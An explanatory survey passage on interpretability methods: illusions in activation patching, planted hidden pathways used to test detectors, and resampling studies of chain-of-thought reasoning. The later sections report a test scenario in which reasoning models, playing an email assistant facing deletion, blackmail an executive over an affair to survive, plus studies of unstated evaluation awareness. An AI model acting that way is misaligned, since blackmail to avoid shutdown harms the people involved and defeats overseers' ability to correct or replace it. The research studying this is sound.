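In the MLP, patching a single direction had a large effect, while patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that does not affect the MLP's output. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that the name mover heads do not use to compute attention. All three patches worked in the residual stream: the direction, the whole activation, and the direction with that part removed.

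The MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

### Whether these directions are illusions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such directions are ordinary facts about distributed representations, which spread information over many neurons. Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, the network computes the three numbers (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals the input. With an original input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, two patches both change the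 output to 5:

- Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5), and 2 × 0 + 5 = 5.
- Patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Makelov and colleagues regard the third number as the real carrier of the signal and the diagonal as an illusion. Wu and colleagues applied the test for illusions to the third number by removing the part of its direction that the output ignores and patching with the rest. The output was only 1.8, so the test seems to reject the direction it should accept.

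This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. Rescaling it restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse. The diagonal also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without. The test leads to the same conclusion about both directions with or without rescaling, so this network is a poor case for judging whether the test works.

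The reply's broader argument doesn't depend on this calculation. Natural activations usually vary partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction that represents real information may well have a component in those dimensions. If removing that component weakens the effect, there is reason to suspect that the direction is spurious, but not proof.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patching the MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name on only 4.2% of the prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example understates the effect because it starts from a near tie, whereas the average logit difference on these prompts is about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues note that several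 components usually contribute to the task, so a component matters if patching it removes almost half of the preference for the right name, even if this rarely reverses the model's choice.

The original paper also reports illusions in factual recall, and the criticism is stronger there. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply produce one particular answer.

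Both successful patches in the toy network put it in a state that natural inputs never produce. On natural inputs, the first and third numbers are always equal, unlike in (1, 0, 5), and the second is always 0, unlike in (3, 2, 1). So an unusual state is not enough reason to reject a patch.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it should represent a certain class but lies outside the set of activations that natural inputs of that class produce. They consider the divergence harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural null-space, which contains the changes that the rest of the computation ignores:

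N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Here ψ is the computation after the patch, X is a set of activations, and v is a change to an activation. If ψ is the output of the toy network, both patches meet this condition because they give the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5).

However, the condition is sufficient only for claims about ψ as a whole. For a claim about which number carries the signal, (1, 0, 5) is still harmless, because the number that doesn't fit has no effect on the output. But (3, 2, 1) is harmful, because its output depends on the second number, which is 0 on every natural input. So whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

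Grant and colleagues also show how one patch can work in both ways. Their small network chooses class A if the sum of three units is above 0, and class B otherwise. The patch takes the average class A activation minus the average class B activation, and adds it to the activation of a class B input.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
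| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The model classifies both patched inputs as class A, so the patch succeeds both times if we look only at the answers. In the first case, the patch activates only unit 3, which is 0 on all natural inputs. In the second, it activates a unit that natural class A inputs also use.

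Some effects of an unusual state appear only in certain contexts, so testing a patch in only one context could miss them. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a number that represents context. When this number is below 0.75, the network still classifies the first patched input as A, but above 0.75 it classifies it as a third class, C. Without the patch, no context value below 1 can produce class C.

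Grant and colleagues propose penalising unusual activations while training a direction. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the properties the patched activation should have. The penalty grows with both the distance and the angle between this average and the patched activation. In a model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without making the patches less successful. In a synthetic task, directions trained with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and it doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They had no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

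### Planting hidden pathways to test detection methods

Detection methods are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which patches in a real model succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint, solved this by adding hidden pathways to real models:

1. Choose a direction in the input to a later MLP, and measure how far it extends along that direction on every benchmark prompt.
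2. Add a unit that activates only above the largest measured value. If that value is 4.0 and the threshold is 4.1, the unit stays at 0 on all the prompts.
3. Connect the unit so that it affects the model's choice of answer when active.
4. Patch the residual stream before that MLP, and record whether the model gives the counterfactual answer.
5. Repeat the patch with the added units switched off. If the answer changes back, the patch had succeeded through the planted pathway.

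The study involved planting 24 units at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One task was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". The whole study comprised 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

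Some pathways used new units or pushed existing neurons outside their normal range. Others spread a signal over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unnatural. For example, if two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but are never active together on natural inputs, then both being at 1 is unnatural even though each value is normal.

#### Distance at the patched site

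A natural first check is to measure how far the patched activation lies from normal ones. Liu and Chen tested several distance measures, using only patches that had produced the counterfactual answer. For these patches, the AUROC is the chance that a false success, which depends on a planted pathway, gets a higher distance score than a genuine success.

| Score | Single neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unnatural |
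|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest normal activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much activations normally vary in each direction | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations close to normal ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Local PCA, which measures distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby normal activations, never scored above 0.62 at separating false successes from genuine ones across the models and tasks. On the task with "he" and "she", both this distance and the nearest-neighbour distance scored below 0.5 in every model, so false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small disturbance, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger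 change. A researcher who accepted only the patches closest to normal activations could therefore keep more of the false successes.

#### Clamping later neurons

The clamping test examines what happens after the patch. Liu and Chen record the range of each later MLP neuron in unpatched runs that give the same answer, leaving out the top and bottom 0.1% of values. They then repeat the patched run while holding every neuron within its range. The score is how much clamping reduces the logit difference, divided by the typical logit difference in unpatched runs. If a patch gives a logit difference of 3 in favour of the counterfactual answer, clamping changes it to −1, and the typical value is 4, the score is (3 − (−1)) / 4 = 1.

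The test works well when single neurons leave their range, but three of the four types of planted pathway were built to make them do so. Liu and Chen describe these high scores as a sanity check, not evidence of reliability in real models. Pathways whose activations are unusual only in combination are harder to detect. On these, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 small, it scored 0.94 on the agreement task but only 0.54 on the pronoun task. First moving the activations close to normal ones raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B. No method was reliable on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

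#### What a trained direction finds

Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, in models where single neurons left their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes got most of their logit difference from a planted pathway. On the agreement task, the average share for each model and type of pathway ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. Therefore, a high success rate for a trained direction is weak evidence about the model's own mechanism.

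Liu and Chen tried penalizing unusual activations in later layers rather than at the patched site. In GPT-2 small, the penalty cut the share of pronoun successes that relied mostly on these planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they prevented the search from using the directions that carry the real signal, the penalty made successes rarer, but at least 92% of those that remained still relied mostly on a planted pathway.

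### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, with indirect object identification as a third task. They counted a patch as suspicious if clamping removed more than one typical logit difference. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successful patches were suspicious in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

The exception was a restricted form of distributed alignment search in Qwen. The search could not use the direction it would normally find or the directions in which the activations varied most. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes were suspicious when Liu and Chen barred one of these high-variance directions, 47 of 155 when they barred four, and 2 of 55 when they barred 32. All the suspicious cases came from patches at the final token. They may reflect hidden pathways, but clamping can exaggerate a dependence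 if later layers respond to it, and there were no planted units to switch off as a check.

These results support parts of both positions. The planted pathways confirm Makelov and colleagues' warning that a search for a direction that works can find one the model doesn't use. But restricted searches in the unmodified Pythia-6.9B succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when only one main direction was barred, and none of the 2,232 successes was suspicious. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that real information is spread over many directions, so blocking a few doesn't remove it.

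The low rates don't establish how common illusions are. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways, it flagged 80% to 94% of the false successes in which single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual. They also patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because they consider it less prone to illusions than MLP neurons. The clamping test covers only MLP neurons at the final token, but the disputed direction in GPT-2 small works by changing where later attention heads attend.

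The normal ranges also came from the same templated prompts as the patches. A neuron value that never occurs on sentences about keys and cabinets may be common in newspaper text, so a patch that pushes a neuron outside its template range could still produce a normal activation for other text. A broader sample would widen the ranges, but they could then include values that are abnormal for the task. Calculating the ranges on both samples would show how much the result depends on the reference text.

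### Practical checks

The following checks apply to a patch or ablation on natural text, such as the passage in which John buys two bottles of water and passes one to Mary.

1. **Vary the replacement.** Use values from natural passages at matching positions, and repeat an ablation with both an average and resampled values. Check that the effect doesn't depend on which passage supplies the value.
2. **Patch the whole activation as well as the direction.** If the direction works and the whole activation doesn't, the patch may be using a hidden pathway or separating signals that normally cancel. For MLP neurons, also remove the part of the direction that the output ignores, and rescale the rest to length 1.
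3. **Examine later layers.** Record each neuron's range on unpatched passages that lead to the same answer, and repeat the patch with the neurons clamped. Then repeat it with the later activations moved close to normal ones, since clamping alone can miss unusual combinations.
4. **Look for backups.** If ablating the name mover heads has little effect, measure which other heads matter more afterwards. Freeze those at their original outputs and repeat the ablation.
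5. **Test trained directions on new material.** Use passages with different people, objects and wording from the ones used in training, and vary the context around the patched token.
6. **Run a positive control.** Plant a pathway that is inactive on the passages, and check that the tests detect patches that use it. Include one in which every neuron stays within its normal range, because a test that misses it can't rule out similar pathways in the unmodified model.

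## Testing causes in written reasoning by editing or resampling

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether a sentence in it affects the answer, a researcher can replace the sentence by hand, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. This carries a risk similar to that of altering the model's internal states. The model may correct or ignore a sentence it would not have written, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that nothing at that point in the reasoning affects the answer.

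Text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, given what it had written so far, and off-policy otherwise. The surest way to get on-policy text is to sample it from the model in that context. Off-policy text usually comes from a person, another model, or the same model in a different context. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds in *Thought Branches*. They argue that studying one chain of thought is not enough, because a model chooses its words partly at random and can reason in many ways from the same prompt.

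### The blackmail scenario

The main scenario comes from earlier work on "agentic misalignment". The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle Johnson will wipe Alex in seven minutes and is having an affair. Alex can send emails, so it can threaten to expose him. A second scenario involves whistleblowing.

Macar and colleagues used four reasoning models: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-R1 and a Nemotron model based on Llama. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan, or self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

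### Estimating the effect of one sentence

Resampling at the level of sentences goes back to *Thought Anchors* (2025). It compares two sets of continuations:

1. Keep the chain up to and including the sentence, and sample continuations.
2. Cut the chain just before the sentence, and sample again. Each continuation now begins with a new sentence in its place.
3. From the second set, discard continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the old one.
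4. Compare the outcomes.

In an invented example, the sentence is "The plan is to threaten Kyle with exposure." Of the 100 new sentences, 40 express the same plan, so the second set has 60 continuations.

| Continuations | Number | Blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Sentence replaced by one with a different meaning | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Of these 60, the plan reappears later | 30 | 21 | 70% |
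| Of these 60, the plan never reappears | 30 | 3 | 10% |

The sentence raises the blackmail rate by 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 45. Macar and colleagues had six outcomes instead of two, so they measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. In this example, the divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.19.

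The second set is essential. In another test, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

### When the content comes back

In half of the 60 continuations, the plan reappears later, so the 30-point estimate understates its effect. Macar and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they measure a sentence's resilience, the number of rounds of resampling before its content stops reappearing. In each round, they find the closest match to the sentence in the new text and, if it is close enough, resample again from there. Second, they recalculate the effect using only continuations in which the content never returns. In the example, this gives 70 − 10 = 60 points, or a divergence of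 0.79.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their effect was also tiny, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible outcomes and a blackmail rate of 70%, a divergence of 0.002 would mean a change of about three percentage points. Planning sentences had a larger effect. The simpler measure, which ignores later repetition, showed little difference between sentence types.

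The result for planning sentences follows partly from how the second measure works, because the measure selects continuations by what happens after the intervention. A model can hardly write a blackmail email without stating the plan somewhere, so continuations that never mention the plan will rarely end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation is harder to explain this way. It also agrees with a separate test in which Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences. Both off-policy and resampled sentences had almost no effect. They conclude that these statements are mostly rationalisations, but don't regard this as definitive because they examined only the models' text, not their internal states.

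### Comparing edited and resampled sentences

The main comparison tested whether an inserted sentence could deter the model. For example, a sentence might express doubt or an ethical concern, or suggest a pause or an alternative. Off-policy sentences were written by hand, or taken from another model's reasoning or the same model's reasoning in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

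Off-policy sentences mostly had near-zero effects on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger and more consistent effects, reducing blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100% for some targets. Macar and colleagues first inserted the sentences at the five positions with the highest measured importance in each chain, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

They also examined the 128 characters before and after each insertion. The table shows how often the model carried on as if the sentence weren't there, and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The last column in each group comes from repeating the test on mathematics problems.

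| Source of the sentence | Ignored: blackmail | Ignored: whistleblowing | Ignored: maths | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing | Plan changed: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
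| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones, but changed their plans almost equally often after either kind. So the models' ignoring off-policy sentences can't fully explain why those sentences had so little effect on the decision. After changing plans, a model may return to the old one, or the new plan may be no better. In one example, a model was considering Kyle's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then turned to exploiting his affair.

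The resampled sentences also differ from the handwritten ones in content. After speculating that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, a model wrote "However, that's speculative" and decided to email the board about the strategic risks of the shutdown. That sentence rejects a particular idea, whereas the handwritten question would fit almost anywhere. Resampling may have more effect partly because its sentences are more relevant to the text before them. Choosing more probable words was not enough to match it, since sentences picked by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect.

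On mathematics problems, the models ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) reports that inserting off-policy text into Qwen3-32B's reasoning changed how often the model complied with requests, in the predicted direction for 10 of 11 insertions. The near-zero effects found for particular scenarios and sentences therefore do not hold for edited text in general.

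### Moving reasoning between prompts

Text copied from one context into another can still be plausible there. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of the chain into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this with one more sentence each time.

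Copying sentences works like activation patching, with text in place of activations. The more sentences the researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some increase was inevitable because they had chosen chains that end in that answer, but the increase was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint biased many small steps. The model without the hint did not immediately reject the copied reasoning, so a sentence's source doesn't by itself determine whether an edit will work.

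### Whether models recognise an edit

In slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues say that off-policy text triggers error correction and that the model treats such text as "not me" or "not relevant". Other studies from 2026 support "not relevant" more than "not me".

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Even when warned that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models detected changes only slightly more often than chance. They did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, so they were probably noticing oddities rather than recognising their own style. When told that there was a change, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions, but a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time.

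A model can also resist an edit without identifying it as foreign. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning in favour of the option they normally reject. Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual choice in 48.6% of cases. In about half of these, it still said the text was its own when asked. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. A model may therefore resist a hand edit even if the edit imitates its style. The test was limited because the researchers could not edit Claude's hidden reasoning, so they placed the text in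 a visible block marked as thinking.

When a question has a right answer, a model can recover from an edit to its reasoning and still reach that answer, which hides the edit's effect. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to the reasoning of nine models on problems all nine had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, even after a false step. Expressions of doubt such as "Wait" became more common just after most changes and returned to their normal level within about five sentences. One model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" after a correct step from another model. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a step didn't matter, and researchers should also check the next few sentences for signs of correction.

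Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It kept the meaning of the reasoning but removed many of its expressions of doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences compared with 15.3% in ordinary reasoning, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. A researcher who rewrites a passage by hand therefore needs a control that changes the style in the same way without changing the meaning.

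### What resampling cannot test

Resampling works only for sentences the model sometimes writes. If a model expresses ethical doubt at a certain point once in 1,000 samples, 100 samples have about a 10% chance of including an example. To test such a sentence, a researcher has to write it by hand or take it from elsewhere, and a weak effect may then be due to error correction by the model.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, even for common sentences. Macar and colleagues call this the method's main limitation. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence would require 8,000 continuations for an 80-sentence chain and 160,000 for 20 such chains. They suggest resampling only at strategically chosen positions.

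Selecting resampled sentences by meaning doesn't hold their other properties constant. A sentence that expresses doubt may also be longer than the original, mention another person or introduce a new plan. The experiment measures the effect of the whole sentence, so attributing that effect to doubt requires more evidence. The researcher can compare the effects of many sentences that express doubt in different ways with the effects of sentences that are similar in length and subject but don't express doubt.

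Removing a sentence may also leave its cause in place. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for the kinds of value in a program) more often in situations that resembled a test. After on-policy resampling removed every detected statement that the model was being tested, the gap in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary situations was still 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. They had trained this behaviour deliberately, so the result shows only that such a gap can persist without the statements. The weak effect of self-preservation sentences therefore doesn't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation that the models don't state.

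A researcher can look for such causes by changing the prompt and letting the model write all of its own reasoning. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026) did this in a whistleblowing scenario about a company's funding. Removing the ethical content changed the model's behaviour most, although the model cited another motive more often. This method tests a possible motive directly, but it doesn't show which sentences in the chain of thought led to the effect, because the whole chain can change with the prompt.
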